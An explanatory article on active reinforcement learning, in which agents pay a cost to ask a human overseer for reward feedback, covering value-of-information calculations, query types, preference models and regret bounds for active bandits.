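# Active reinforcement learning: agents that choose when to ask a human what is valued

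## What active reinforcement learning is

Active reinforcement learning (ARL) is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, must ask to find out how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning generally, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to favour the actions that earn more. The standard theory assumes that the agent sees this reward after every action without penalty, but an ARL agent sees it only on request. Each request, or query, carries a penalty, which usually represents the time of a person, the overseer, who has to judge what the agent has done. The agent therefore has to work out both what the overseer values and when it knows enough to stop asking.

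*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces the problem with a medical trial of two treatments. Giving either one costs little, but every further patient adds a £5,000 bill for doctors to assess the result. After 200 trials, the difference between the average evaluations is tiny. Whether the trial should continue depends partly on how many patients are still waiting, which the results don't show. Suppose the better treatment is worth £100 more per patient and 40 patients are waiting. Choosing the right treatment for all of them gains at most £4,000, so a £5,000 evaluation can't be worth its cost, however informative it is. With 4,000 patients waiting, the right choice is worth up to £400,000, and another evaluation may be well worth its cost if it has a fair chance of changing the choice. The gain an agent can expect from an answer is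 called the answer's value of information, and estimating it is much of what makes ARL difficult.

### The formal problem

The trial is an example of a bandit, a repeated choice among a fixed set of options whose average rewards the agent does not know. One patient's treatment has no effect on the options open to the next. In many other tasks, an action does affect later options. For example, a robot that drives into a corner has fewer moves afterwards. Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives the reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The horizon is the number of steps the agent has in which to act.

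Schulze and Evans define an ARL problem as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first five parts make up an ordinary MDP: states S, actions A, transition probabilities P, reward function R and horizon τ. The sixth, c > 0, is the query cost, in the same units as reward. At the start the agent knows everything in the tuple except P and R.

At step t the agent is in state sₜ and picks two things together: an action aₜ and an indicator iₜ, which is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it does not. The environment then produces a reward and a next state. If the agent queried, it sees the reward and pays c. If it did not, it sees the next state and no reward. Its total return is

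Return(T) = Σₜ [ R(sₜ, aₜ) − iₜ · c ],

where the sum runs over the steps from 0 to T. (In a task that repeats in episodes, τ is the length of one episode and T covers all of them.)

The indicator iₜ multiplies only the query cost, so rewards the agent doesn't observe still count in full. Suppose an agent takes ten actions worth 1 each, and each query costs 0.5. If it queries three times, it ends with 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. If it queries every time, it ends with 5, and if it never queries, it ends with 10. Never querying does best here only because the actions happened to be good. If they had been worth −1 each, the agent would have lost 10 without knowing it.

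In a small example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch reward monitoring on or off. With monitoring on, it sees its rewards but receives a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collect a reward there without seeing it. But to learn this, the agent first has to press the button, which is not part of the best policy.

The agent starts without knowing R, so it keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions, and where needed the transition probabilities, that it may be facing. This distribution is its belief. After each observation, the agent applies Bayesian updating by multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the observation, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Schulze and Evans write a missing reward as ⊥, and the agent does not update its belief on this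 symbol. The agent sees the next state whether or not it queries, so it needs queries only to learn about rewards.

How hard the problem is depends on the size of c relative to the returns at stake. Schulze and Evans note that if c is very large, the agent should never query and instead act on its initial belief. If c is very small, it can query every time and use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Between these extremes, it has to choose when to query, and ordinary algorithms are little help with that.

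The formulation goes back to *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which states it for both bandits and MDPs. For bandits, the paper measures performance by regret, the expected shortfall against an agent that picks the best option every round and never queries. Let μ* be the average reward of the best option, Rₜ the reward in round t, c the penalty for a query, and Qₜ an indicator equal to 1 in rounds with a query and 0 otherwise. The regret over n rounds is then the expected value of Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ). Both inferior choices and queries add to regret, so a query is worth making only if it reduces the expected loss from inferior choices by more than c.

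Krueger and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that answers arrive without delay and that the agent can ask only about the action it is taking now, never about a past or hypothetical one. They acknowledge that both assumptions have limits. Keeping a person on call is expensive, which a penalty for asking that varies with the situation could reflect, and an agent that acts much faster than a human cannot get instant answers. The restriction to current actions has a better rationale. The overseer may notice features of the situation that the agent's description leaves out, and can then judge the real case better than a hypothetical one. But the agent must perform an action in order to ask about it, so the overseer's answer can teach the agent that the action was harmful but comes too late to prevent it.

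Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that ARL also assumes the agent can observe any reward by querying. In their more general model, a separate process called the monitor determines which rewards the agent can see and when, and the agent's actions can influence it. For example, a human supervisor might never be available in the evening. The task stays the same when the supervisor is away, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. But if some rewards are never observable, no amount of querying guarantees that the agent will find the best policy. After enough failed attempts to observe such a reward, their agent assumes that it has the lowest possible value.

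### What ARL takes from its two parents

ARL takes the idea of rationing labels from active learning. In a classification task, an active learner decides which items a person should label, hoping to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. An ARL agent can similarly use an answer about one situation to learn about the rewards in others that resemble it. But an active learner aims for an accurate model, whereas an ARL agent aims for a high return and needs accuracy only where it would change what the agent does. Krueger and colleagues give the starting board in chess as an example. Every game passes through it exactly once, whatever the policy, so knowing its reward cannot improve anyone's play. An ARL agent therefore has no reason to query that reward, though a program whose task was to model all the rewards would.

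An active learner can often pick any item from a pool it already holds, but under the second assumption above, an ARL agent must reach a state before asking about it. Getting there may take more effort than the query.

ARL takes from reinforcement learning the MDP, the delayed consequences of actions, and the dilemma between trying unfamiliar actions and repeating familiar ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees every reward, so it learns about an action's reward whenever it tries the action. An ARL agent sees the reward only when it queries. If it tries an unfamiliar action without querying, it bears the risk and learns nothing about the reward. Krueger and colleagues conclude that in a bandit the agent should try an option it believes inferior only if it also queries. Several standard exploration methods also fail in ARL, because each query subtracts c from the agent's score,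 so taking an action and querying always scores worse than taking the same action without querying.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to train a system to do active learning. Woodward and Finn (2017), in *Active One-shot Learning*, used it to train a classifier that receives a stream of images and, for each one, either predicts the label or accepts a penalty to be told it. Like an ARL agent, the classifier weighs the benefit of an answer against the penalty for asking, but its task is still to label images correctly. The overseer gives it a fact about the image, whereas in ARL the overseer judges how good the agent's conduct was.

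### What the agent can ask

In the original definition, a query returns the reward for the current action. Later work applies the same reasoning to other kinds of questions, which differ in how much effort they take to answer and what information the answer gives.

| Query | What the overseer provides | The options behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the current action | A number or rating | The points on the scale |
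| Comparison | A verdict on which of two behaviours is better | The two behaviours |
| Preferred action | The action to take in a given state | The actions available there |
| Demonstration | A performance of the task | Every performance the overseer could have given |
| Question in words | A reply about, say, whether speed matters more than cost | The replies that the question allows |

The last column follows *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Jeon and colleagues, which treats many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. The agent can learn from what the person picked because it knows, or guesses, what else the person could have picked. It can see the options in a comparison but has to assume them in a demonstration, and a wrong assumption leads it to wrong conclusions about the reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this scheme to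 six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections (changes the overseer makes to a behaviour the agent has shown).

Some of these queries are harder to answer than others. A comparison only requires the person to evaluate two options, and choosing one gives the agent at most one bit of information. A demonstration requires the person to imagine a course of action and then show or describe it, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That takes more effort and sometimes more skill, but a single demonstration can contain dozens of choices. A single constant c is therefore a fair approximation only when the agent asks one kind of question.

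An overseer's rating of an action can represent either the reward for that action alone or the action's value, which includes its later consequences. Krueger and colleagues treat the rating as a reward. They note that TAMER, an earlier framework for training agents with human feedback, typically treats it as a value. A person who rates a chess sacrifice highly is presumably rating its value, and an agent that treats that rating as a reward will count the later benefits twice.

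### Modelling a noisy answer

People do not answer consistently, so the agent needs a model of how answers depend on rewards. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two behaviours, the probability that the overseer prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [ exp r(A) + exp r(B) ].

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, likens this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. Overseers in that paper's experiments compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them, and the experiments excluded any pair they could not compare from the data. The formula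 is still standard. In *PrefMoE* (2026), for instance, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of a clip, and training adjusts the predictions until they fit the overseer's recorded choices. A predictor of this kind is called a reward model, and it can supply rewards when the overseer is absent.

The Boltzmann model extends the idea to any number of options. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β · R(a)). The rationality parameter β, in the notation of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), is zero or greater. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

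Suppose an agent considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the first, behaviour A is better than B by 1 unit, and under the second it is worse by 1 unit. An overseer with β = 1 picks the truly better behaviour with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the agent asks and the overseer picks A, then by Bayes' rule the agent's belief in the first reward function rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A second answer in favour of A raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. Each answer changes the belief less than the one before, although every query carries the same penalty. With β = 2, a single answer in favour of A would raise the belief to 0.88. These figures assume that the overseer's errors are independent. Someone who has just answered a question may simply repeat the answer, making later queries much less informative.

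In this model, doubling all the rewards and halving β gives exactly the same choice probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards. This matters for ARL in particular because the agent has to subtract a query cost from a reward. It must therefore get the scale from another source, such as a known conversion rate between reward and the overseer's time. Krueger and colleagues avoid this problem because their queries return the reward itself.

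The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry form as an approximation that often works well. The form's weakness is that it assumes people err only at random. Evans's slides, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, give the example of a person who smokes every week but wants to quit. An agent that assumes this person errs only at random will infer that they prefer to smoke, and it will become more confident the longer it watches.

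### Origin and other uses of the name

David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier presented ARL at a 2016 workshop of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and posted the paper publicly in 2020. Evans led the work, according to the *Annual Review 2016* of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he was then a research fellow. Both this paper and the later one by Schulze and Evans acknowledge a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research. The grant appears to be the $227,212 that the funder lists for *Inferring Human Values*, a project to learn people's preferences from their choices even though people plan badly and give in to impulses.

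Both that project and active reinforcement learning (ARL) address the difficulty of obtaining good human judgements. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a progress report for the funder, describes joint work by Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Krueger on predicting "expensive human judgments". A person's considered opinion takes long deliberation, so the researchers wanted systems that use active learning and learn mostly from signals that take less effort to collect. Krueger and colleagues make a similar case for rewards. Driving in a busy city or holding a conversation involves concepts such as safety and enjoyment, which people understand but programmers struggle to write down. A person can instead judge the agent's actions as they occur, which avoids scoring situations that never arise but still takes considerable labour. In another set of slides, *Safe RL + Human Intervention*,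 Evans says that an algorithm for learning someone's values should converge on the right policy, do so with little data, and be safe while it learns. He places ARL under the second requirement. Nothing in the definition of ARL would make the agent safe while it learns.

The phrase "active reinforcement learning" has at least two other meanings. In textbooks, "active" and "passive" describe whether the agent picks its own actions. The passive agent in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, follows a fixed policy and only estimates how good each state is. Course slides from Virginia Tech draw the same contrast, and both kinds of learner in the slides observe the reward of every state they visit. In this sense almost any agent that learns by trial and error is active, whether or not it ever asks what its reward is.

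*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong, 2008) uses the name for a way of directing exploration. The agent starts from an expert's rough model of the task. For each action in each state, it estimates how far the transition probabilities or the reward would have to differ from the expert's figures for the current best policy to stop being best. It then tries the actions with the smallest margins first. In the paper's example, a surveillance helicopter should stay away from the ground whether low flight ends in a crash 90% or 95% of the time, so the exact figure hardly matters, but the chance of getting a good photograph from a given angle matters a great deal. The method shares with ARL the principle that a fact is worth finding out only if it could change the policy, but it has no overseer and no penalty for seeing a reward.

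Some later work resembles ARL in name or form. *Active Deep Q-Learning with Demonstration* describes an agent that asks for demonstrations during training. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) subtracts observation costs from the total reward, much as the ARL formula does, but these are the costs of observing the state of the world, as when a doctor orders a scan.

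## Calculating what an answer is worth

An answer's value of information (VOI) is the difference between two expected values:

VOI = expected value of the best decision after the answer − expected value of the best decision now.

The agent does not know in advance what the answer will be, so the first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. VOI does not include the query cost c. Krueger and colleagues note that an ideal agent queries when VOI is larger than c.

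### An example: clearing out old papers

Suppose an agent that tidies a house could clear out a stack of old papers. Clearing them is worth +10 to the owner if she no longer needs them and −20 if she still does. Leaving them is worth 0. The agent believes with probability 0.7 that the owner would want them cleared, and asking her subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome.

If the agent clears the papers without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. That is slightly better than leaving them, so an agent that could not ask would clear them.

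Now suppose the owner's answer is certain to be right. With probability 0.7 the owner says to clear the papers, and the agent gains 10. With probability 0.3 the owner says to leave them, and the agent gets 0 instead of losing 20. The expected value is 7, so the VOI is 7 − 1 = 6. Asking subtracts 2 from the agent's reward, which leaves a net gain of 4.

Suppose an owner who answers from memory is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The agent then hears "clear them" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. By Bayes' rule, this answer raises its belief that clearing is right from 0.70 to about 0.90, which makes clearing worth about 7.1. With probability 0.38 it hears "leave them", and its belief falls to about 0.37. Clearing would then be worth about −8.9, so the agent leaves the papers and gets 0. The weighted average over the two answers is 4.4, so the VOI is 3.4 and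 the net gain from asking is 1.4.

The value of an answer depends on the agent's initial belief as well as on the answer's quality. If the agent starts out 95% sure that the owner wants the papers cleared, clearing them unasked is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. A perfect answer raises this only to 9.5. An answer that is 80% reliable does not raise it, because after hearing "leave them" the agent would still be about 83% sure that clearing is right. Clearing is the better choice whenever that belief is above two thirds, so the agent would clear the papers whatever the owner said.

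| Initial belief | Value of acting unasked | Answer | VOI | VOI minus query cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | Always right | 6 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 1 | Right 80% of the time | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | Always right | 1 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | Right 80% of the time | 0 | −2 |

### Perfect and sample information

Perfect information is an answer that settles the question. Sample information is an answer that only shifts the probabilities, and it gets its name from the standard case of a statistician estimating a quantity from a sample. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) defines the expected value of each. It also defines the net gain of sampling, shown in the last column of the table, as the expected value of the sample information minus the expected cost of getting it.

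The value of perfect information is easy to calculate and sets an upper limit on the value of any real answer, even though perfect information is rarely available. It equals the expected loss from choosing wrongly by acting now. For the papers this is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which the agent can calculate without modeling how reliably the owner answers. Raiffa and Schlaifer use this limit to bound how much information is worth considering. With an expected loss of 6 and a cost of 2 per query, no plan with more than three queries can be worthwhile. One 80% answer is worth 3.4, which leaves an expected loss of 2.6, so at most one more query could be worthwhile. A second independent answer of the same quality would not be, because it raises the total VOI only to 3.56.

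These subtractions make sense only if the benefit of a decision and the cost of information are in the same unit, and if each extra unit matters equally to the decision-maker. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that people can often find such a unit even when no money is involved. The director of a clinic testing a new drug might use patients cured to measure both the benefit of adopting the drug and the cost of the trial. A manager who would pay about D dollars to avoid an administrative annoyance can subtract D wherever the annoyance arises. The designer of an ARL agent must make the same kind of judgement to set c.

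When several things are uncertain, learning one can be worth far more than learning another. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, gave an example in a 1966 article, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost exactly would add 1/96 to that profit. Learning the rival bid would add 27 times as much, though the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. If the company knows the rival bid, it can decide whether to win the contract, by bidding just below that bid or staying out, whereas knowing its own cost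 only helps it adjust a bid that may lose anyway.

Learning both numbers would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. With both, the company can take exactly those contracts that make a profit. An agent with several questions therefore can't value them one at a time and add up the results.

### Why free information has no negative expected value

In the last row of the table, the answer is worth zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that the expected value of information is never negative if the information is free and the agent may ignore it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is correct relative to that evidence.

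The example of clearing the papers shows how the proof works. With an initial belief of 0.7 and an answer that is right 80% of the time, the expected value of clearing splits into two parts. Cases where the owner would say "clear them" contribute 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4. Cases where the owner would say "leave them" contribute 0.14 × 10 − 0.24 × 20 = −3.4. An agent that clears the papers without asking gets both parts, which sum to 1. An agent that waits for the answer can keep the 4.4 and replace the −3.4 with 0 by leaving the papers alone when told to.

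In general, let V(j, k) be the part of decision j's expected value that comes from the cases in which the answer is k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ V(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ V(j, k).

On the left, the agent picks the best decision for each answer, while on the right it must pick one decision for all answers. It could also pick the same decision every time on the left, so the left side can't be smaller. The two sides are equal only when one decision is best whatever the answer. For example, with an initial belief of 0.95, the two parts of the value of clearing are 7.4 and 1.1. Both are positive, so clearing is best either way and the answer has no value.

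Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved this result before Good's note, in a manuscript published decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared a gambler betting repeatedly with more and with less information.

The proof assumes that the agent picks the decision with the highest expected value and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the query costs nothing, not even time, that asking does not alter the facts that determine whether a decision turns out well, and that every decision available before the query is still available after it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and then discusses what the proof presupposes. Wheeler describes the traditional reply, that supposed exceptions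 involve a hidden cost of learning. That reply works well for some cases, such as when the recycling lorry leaves while the agent waits for an answer and the agent loses the chance to clear the papers.

The loss from misjudging the overseer's reliability is harder to describe as part of learning. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the papers should go, and the owner's answer is right 80% of the time, but the agent treats it as always right. It then leaves the papers whenever the owner says to. Its expected value is 7.4, compared with 8.5 if it had never asked, so asking makes it 1.1 worse off even though the answer is free. This is consistent with Good's result, which concerns the value an agent expects given its own beliefs, because this agent would have expected to gain from asking.

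Even when all the assumptions hold, asking is guaranteed to help only on average. With an initial belief of 0.7 and an 80% accurate answer, there is a 14% chance that the owner wrongly says to leave the papers and the agent gives up a gain of 10. Asking is still better on average because there is also a 24% chance that the owner correctly says to leave them, which avoids a loss of 20. Accurate information can also lead to a worse result if other things remain uncertain. In a 1967 sequel in the same collection, Howard calculates that learning its own cost leaves the bidding company with a lower profit in 7 cases out of 32 and makes no difference in 19. For example, a company that learns its cost is low lowers its bid, and it earns less if the higher bid would also have won.

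### The calculation as a procedure

The same calculation works for any decision and any query, as long as the agent can list the possible answers:

1. List the decisions available. In a task with many steps, each decision is a policy.
2. For each query under consideration, list the possible answers and use the current belief to calculate how probable each one is.
3. For each answer, work out the updated belief.
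4. Re-plan: find the best decision under each updated belief, and its expected value.
5. Average these values over the answers, using the probabilities from step 2, and subtract the value of the best decision now. The result is the query's VOI.
6. Subtract the query cost. Make the query with the largest result if that result is positive, and otherwise act without asking.

Raiffa and Schlaifer call this preposterior analysis, because the agent works through its updated (posterior) beliefs before it has any answer. They stress that whether to collect any information at all always depends critically on the initial belief when information can be collected only once or each round has a substantial fixed cost. The papers show this, since the same question at the same price is worth asking at an initial belief of 0.70 but not at 0.95. After a large sample, though, people who started with different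 beliefs will often agree on what to do.

If the value of perfect information is below the query cost, as it is for the papers at 0.95, no single query can be worth making, so the agent can skip steps 2 to 5.

Step 4 usually takes the most computation. For the papers, re-planning means comparing two numbers, but in an MDP the agent has to solve the whole task again with the updated belief for every possible answer to every query it considers. With 100 possible queries and four answers to each, choosing one query requires solving the task 400 times.

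The procedure is also myopic, meaning it assumes that no further query will follow, so it can undervalue a question. At an initial belief of 0.95, a single answer that is 80% reliable is worth nothing, but two independent ones are worth 0.26 together, because hearing "leave them" twice would change the decision. Allowing for later queries multiplies the computation, since the agent has to plan for every sequence of answers.

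### Choosing queries by expected gain or by uncertainty

The papers show why the simpler rule of asking about whatever the agent is most uncertain about can fail. The agent is most uncertain at a belief of 0.5, where a perfect answer is worth 5. But the answer is worth most, about 6.7, at a belief of two thirds, where clearing and leaving are equally good. The value of an answer also depends on the stakes. If clearing were worth +1 or −2 instead of +10 or −20, an agent at 0.7 would be just as uncertain, but a perfect answer would be worth only 0.6, less than a query cost of 2. A query is therefore worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision and the expected improvement exceeds the query cost.

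Howard makes the same objection to guiding decisions with Shannon's information theory, which measures information by probabilities alone. If losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, the theory assigns the same amount of information to learning of either.

Robert Cohn, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, tested the two approaches in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011). They consider an agent that knows how its actions change the world but is unsure which of a finite set of reward functions the overseer has. The agent can ask which action the overseer would take in a given state, including one it may never reach. They study which question is best to ask, having addressed whether to ask at all in earlier work.

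Their first method, Expected Myopic Gain, is the procedure above. For each possible answer, it updates the agent's belief and uses that belief to compare the new best policy with the policy the agent would have followed without asking. It then averages the differences in expected value, weighted by the probability of each answer. For the papers at 0.7, the gain is 0 if the owner says "clear them", since the decision stays the same. If the owner says "leave them", the gain is about 8.95, the loss the agent avoids. Multiplying this by 0.38, the probability of that answer, gives 3.4, the same VOI as before.

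The agent updates its belief by applying the Boltzmann model to the long-term value of each action. Because the agent is uncertain only about rewards, a policy's expected value over all the candidate reward functions equals its value under their average. The agent can therefore re-plan once, for the average reward function, instead of weighing every candidate separately. This shortcut does not work in general if the agent is also uncertain about how its actions change the world.

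The rival method, Active Sampling, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009, looks for the state where the agent is most uncertain about the overseer's best action. It does not account for how likely the agent is to reach that state or how bad a mistake there would be.

The first test used Puddle World, a grid of 441 cells with two centres that each give off positive or negative reward. There were 2,500 possible reward functions. The overseer was a program that followed the best policy for the true one, so the answers contained no human error. After each of up to five queries, Cohn and colleagues measured policy loss, the long-term value the agent loses by following its own policy instead of the overseer's. They repeated the test with different discount factors, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much weight later rewards get. With values near 1, rewards in the distant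 future count almost as much as rewards now.

Expected Myopic Gain always chose a better first query than Active Sampling, as theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.2, where only the next few steps matter much, it stayed well ahead, and Active Sampling did about as well as random querying. Expected Myopic Gain's queries were about cells near the start, while Active Sampling's were about uncertain cells anywhere on the grid. At 0.9, Expected Myopic Gain was ahead on queries two to four. At 0.99, the gap shrank, and Active Sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth queries. This can happen because choosing the best next query each time does not guarantee the best set of five. At 0.999, Expected Myopic Gain led again. The agent would spend so long near its goal that a brief detour through a puddle hardly mattered, and the method's queries focused on the area around the goal.

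The second test accounted for computing time. The agent had to learn an overseer's preferences for driving on a busy highway, with 1,000 candidate reward functions and infinitely many possible states. Neither method could consider every question, so each chose from a random sample. Active Sampling evaluated a question about 200 times faster because it could compute the best policy for each candidate reward function in advance and then only had to adjust the probabilities of those functions, whereas Expected Myopic Gain had to compute a new policy for every possible answer. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a single question, Active Sampling did better because it could evaluate far more questions in that time. With more time, Expected Myopic Gain did better.

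Cohn and colleagues then combined the two methods. Their hybrid used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions, then spent the remaining time applying Expected Myopic Gain to the most promising. When the agent asked a single question, the hybrid matched or beat both methods at every time limit. When the agent asked a series of questions, with about two seconds to choose each, the hybrid ranked 16 candidates and fully evaluated two. It did better than Active Sampling choosing from 400 candidates and better than Expected Myopic Gain choosing from two, and it took only about 4% longer than the latter. Expected Myopic Gain choosing from four candidates took twice as long and beat the hybrid from the third question on. Larger samples continued to improve the hybrid and Expected Myopic Gain, but not Active Sampling. The agent's uncertainty worked well for narrowing down the candidates, but choosing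 well among those that remained required estimating what each answer would be worth.

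## Deciding when to stop asking

In a medical trial, unlike the single decision to clear out a stack of papers, an answer about one patient helps with all the later ones. Its value therefore depends on how many patients are waiting and which further questions the agent might ask. Krueger and colleagues call the simplest problem of this kind the active bandit. It has K options with fixed reward distributions and n rounds, and the agent knows n in advance. Seeing a reward incurs a query cost c, which is included in the agent's regret.

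### Why all the queries come first

If the agent does not query in round 10, it enters round 11 with the same belief and one fewer round in which to use an answer. So if querying was not worthwhile in round 10, it is not worthwhile in round 11 either. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then never again. The agent need not fix that number in advance, because it can stop sooner if the early answers are clear.

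In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about rules that may be far from optimal. If a rule has no random element and decides whether to query using only the answers so far, a round without a query leaves its input unchanged, so it never queries again.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that an agent gains nothing by spacing its queries out instead of making them all at the start. From any strategy, they build a second one that asks first and then stops. The second agent simulates the first, but at the start it carries out only the rounds in which the first would query. This leaves a list of the options that the first agent would have chosen without asking. The second agent draws one of these at random and chooses it in every remaining round. On average, that option earns as much per round as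 the whole list would have, so the two strategies have the same expected regret.

These arguments assume that the reward distributions never change and that every round presents the same choice. If rewards drift, an agent that has stopped asking cannot notice the change or be corrected by its overseer's answers. If the situation varies from round to round, an agent that has long since stopped asking in familiar situations may still have good reason to ask in an unfamiliar one.

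### Why paying to look makes the problem harder

In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit and n^(2/3) in an active bandit, because telling two similar options apart adds more regret there.

If the average rewards of two options differ by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations in either kind of bandit. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses only Δ each time it observes the worse option, so the total loss from the comparison is about 1/Δ. In an active bandit, the agent also loses c with each observation, and the total loss is about c/Δ². If the agent instead picks an option without comparing them, it risks losing Δ in every round, or nΔ over n rounds.

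The worst gap is one at which comparing and guessing add the same regret. For the ordinary bandit that gap is n^(−1/2), which makes the regret about n^(1/2). For the active bandit it is (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3). With 10,000 rounds and c = 1, the two regrets are roughly 100 and 464, leaving out constant factors. With a thousand times as many rounds, the first grows 32-fold and the second 100-fold. The active bandit's regret grows more slowly with the query cost c, only doubling when c rises eightfold, because the agent makes a quarter as many queries.

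Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate. In their proof, all the coins are fair except one, which has a small edge of (c/n)^(1/3), and the agent doesn't know which one it is. An agent needs about (n/c)^(2/3) observed flips to detect an edge that small, and these cost about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3). If it observes far fewer, it will probably choose the wrong coin in most rounds and lose a similar amount of reward.

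The same growth rate appears in the theory of partial monitoring, which covers repeated decisions whose feedback may not reveal how well the agent did. Krueger and colleagues fit the active bandit into this theory by counting each option twice, once with a query and once without. The feedback is then either a reward or a blank. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proves that, with two possible outcomes, worst-case regret can grow at only four rates, apart from some degenerate cases. The descriptions in the last column follow *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023).

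| Class | Worst-case regret | What the agent must give up to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Nothing, since it has nothing to learn |
| Easy | n^(1/2) | A little |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | A lot |
| Hopeless | n | No action gives the information it needs |

Ordinary bandits belong to the easy class, while active bandits belong to the hard one. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) reports that the same four classes hold for random rewards with any finite number of outcomes, and that a condition called local observability separates easy problems from hard ones. Roughly, a problem meets the condition if the agent can compare two candidates for the best action using only actions that might themselves be best. Active bandits do not meet the condition because a query always lowers the score, so only actions without a query can be best, and those actions give no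 feedback.

### Why a myopic agent stops too early

The procedure in the previous section calculates the value of a query as if no other would follow. In an active bandit, this can make the agent stop before it has asked anything. Suppose the agent knows that option A gives an average reward of 0.6 per round. Option B gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent is unsure how often it gives 1. Its belief about B is Beta(2, 2), a standard distribution for an unknown success rate. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), so the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from B and prefers A. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

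If the agent queries B once and sees a success, B's mean rises to 3/5, which only equals A's. If it sees a failure, B's mean falls to 2/5. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch from A, so a single query has zero value no matter how many rounds remain, and a myopic agent commits to A immediately.

Two successes in a row would raise the mean for B to 4/6, or 0.667. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Switching to B would then gain 0.067 per round, or about 67 over 1,000 rounds, so the expected gain before subtracting query costs is about 20. At c = 2, the two queries cost 4, but the expected cost falls to 3 if the agent stops asking after a first failure.

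The next table shows the value of asking for several answers about B together. It leaves out the small amount of reward the agent gives up by choosing B while it asks.

| Answers bought | Value over 1,000 rounds | Query costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 10 | 38 | 20 | 18 |

The first answer can be worth nothing, the second a great deal, and later ones less and less. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces this observation to Radner and Stiglitz (1984). The uneven value of answers also affects how an agent should spread its queries. Frazier and Powell (2010) show in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that with many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to examine all of them equally.

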